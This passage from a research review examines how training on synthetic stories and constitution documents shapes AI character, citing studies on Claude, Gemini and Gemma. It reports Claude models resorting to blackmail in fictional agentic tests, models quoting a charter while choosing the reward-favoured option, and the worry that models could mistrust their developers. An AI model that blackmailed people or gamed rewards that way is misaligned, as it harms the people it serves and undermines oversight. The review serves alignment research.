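The strongest claims for this kind of training come from Anthropic, which uses it in its products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. They considered whether training after pretraining had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in that training. Nearly all the safety data consisted of chats without tools. They argue that a model working as an agent therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

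One of their tests fits this account well. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if safety training had mainly changed the character called Claude. They also found that 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. But they didn't remove any science fiction from the corpus, so the claim that science fiction caused the original behaviour is still an inference.

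Kutasov and colleagues cut Claude's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on positive stories and a larger set of documents about its constitution, the text in which Anthropic sets out the character it wants Claude to have. Some of the stories described a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Fiction had only a weak effect in the experiments of Tice and colleagues. Claude's greater size may explain the difference, or the stories may have worked because they showed the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

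Fine-tuning could produce equally striking changes. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant declining to misbehave, in situations very like the test, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also discussed the ethics of the choice reduced it to about 3%. Training on 85 million tokens of test-like situations brought the rate down to about 1%, and just 3 million tokens in which the assistant advises users about their own dilemmas did as well. This result can be counted as support for the later-training view, since the improvement came from example conversations. But such a small set of conversations about other people's problems could hardly have taught the model everything it needed to behave well as an agent, so the training probably drew on something the model already had.

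Other developers and researchers have had more mixed results:

- Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar method for Gemini 3 Flash. Documents improved most of the behavioural tests but not all, while fine-tuning on conversations improved every one. The team spent many weeks without success, partly because midtraining kept damaging the model's abilities.
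- Desiree Cho and colleagues (2026) studied midtraining on constitutional documents. As Baines and colleagues summarise it, they found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones after fine-tuning when the model had to resist pressure or resolve a conflict.

Google DeepMind's early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, much as the trading clerk kept endorsing a charter it had stopped following. Claude had a related problem. It answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can learn facts about a character without fully taking it on, which is why Minder and colleagues needed fine-tuning to make the assistant adopt their persona.

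*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a more speculative worry. Synthetic documents describe events that no other text mentions, so a capable model might recognise that they are made up and come to mistrust the people who made them. None of these experiments tested for that, and a model that mistrusted its developers might still give good answers on a questionnaire.

The documents' effect seems to survive reinforcement learning (RL) in some cases and not others. In a small Claude model, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through RL, and behaviour continued to improve. But Kutasov and colleagues chose RL environments that target harmlessness, so the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. OpenAI's experiment rewarded mathematics, code and reasoning, and the difference between the effects of good and bad stories mostly disappeared on unfamiliar questions.

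Baines and colleagues compared training methods using examples in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice. The charter documents raised charter-following in Gemma 4 by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 with RL and no written reasoning. Models that did write out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew. Finding the lowest price takes one comparison, while applying the charter takes several, so RL may have reinforced the easier way to earn the same reward.

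A harder test would be RL that rewards behaviour the documents condemn. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating, and they say developers still need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.
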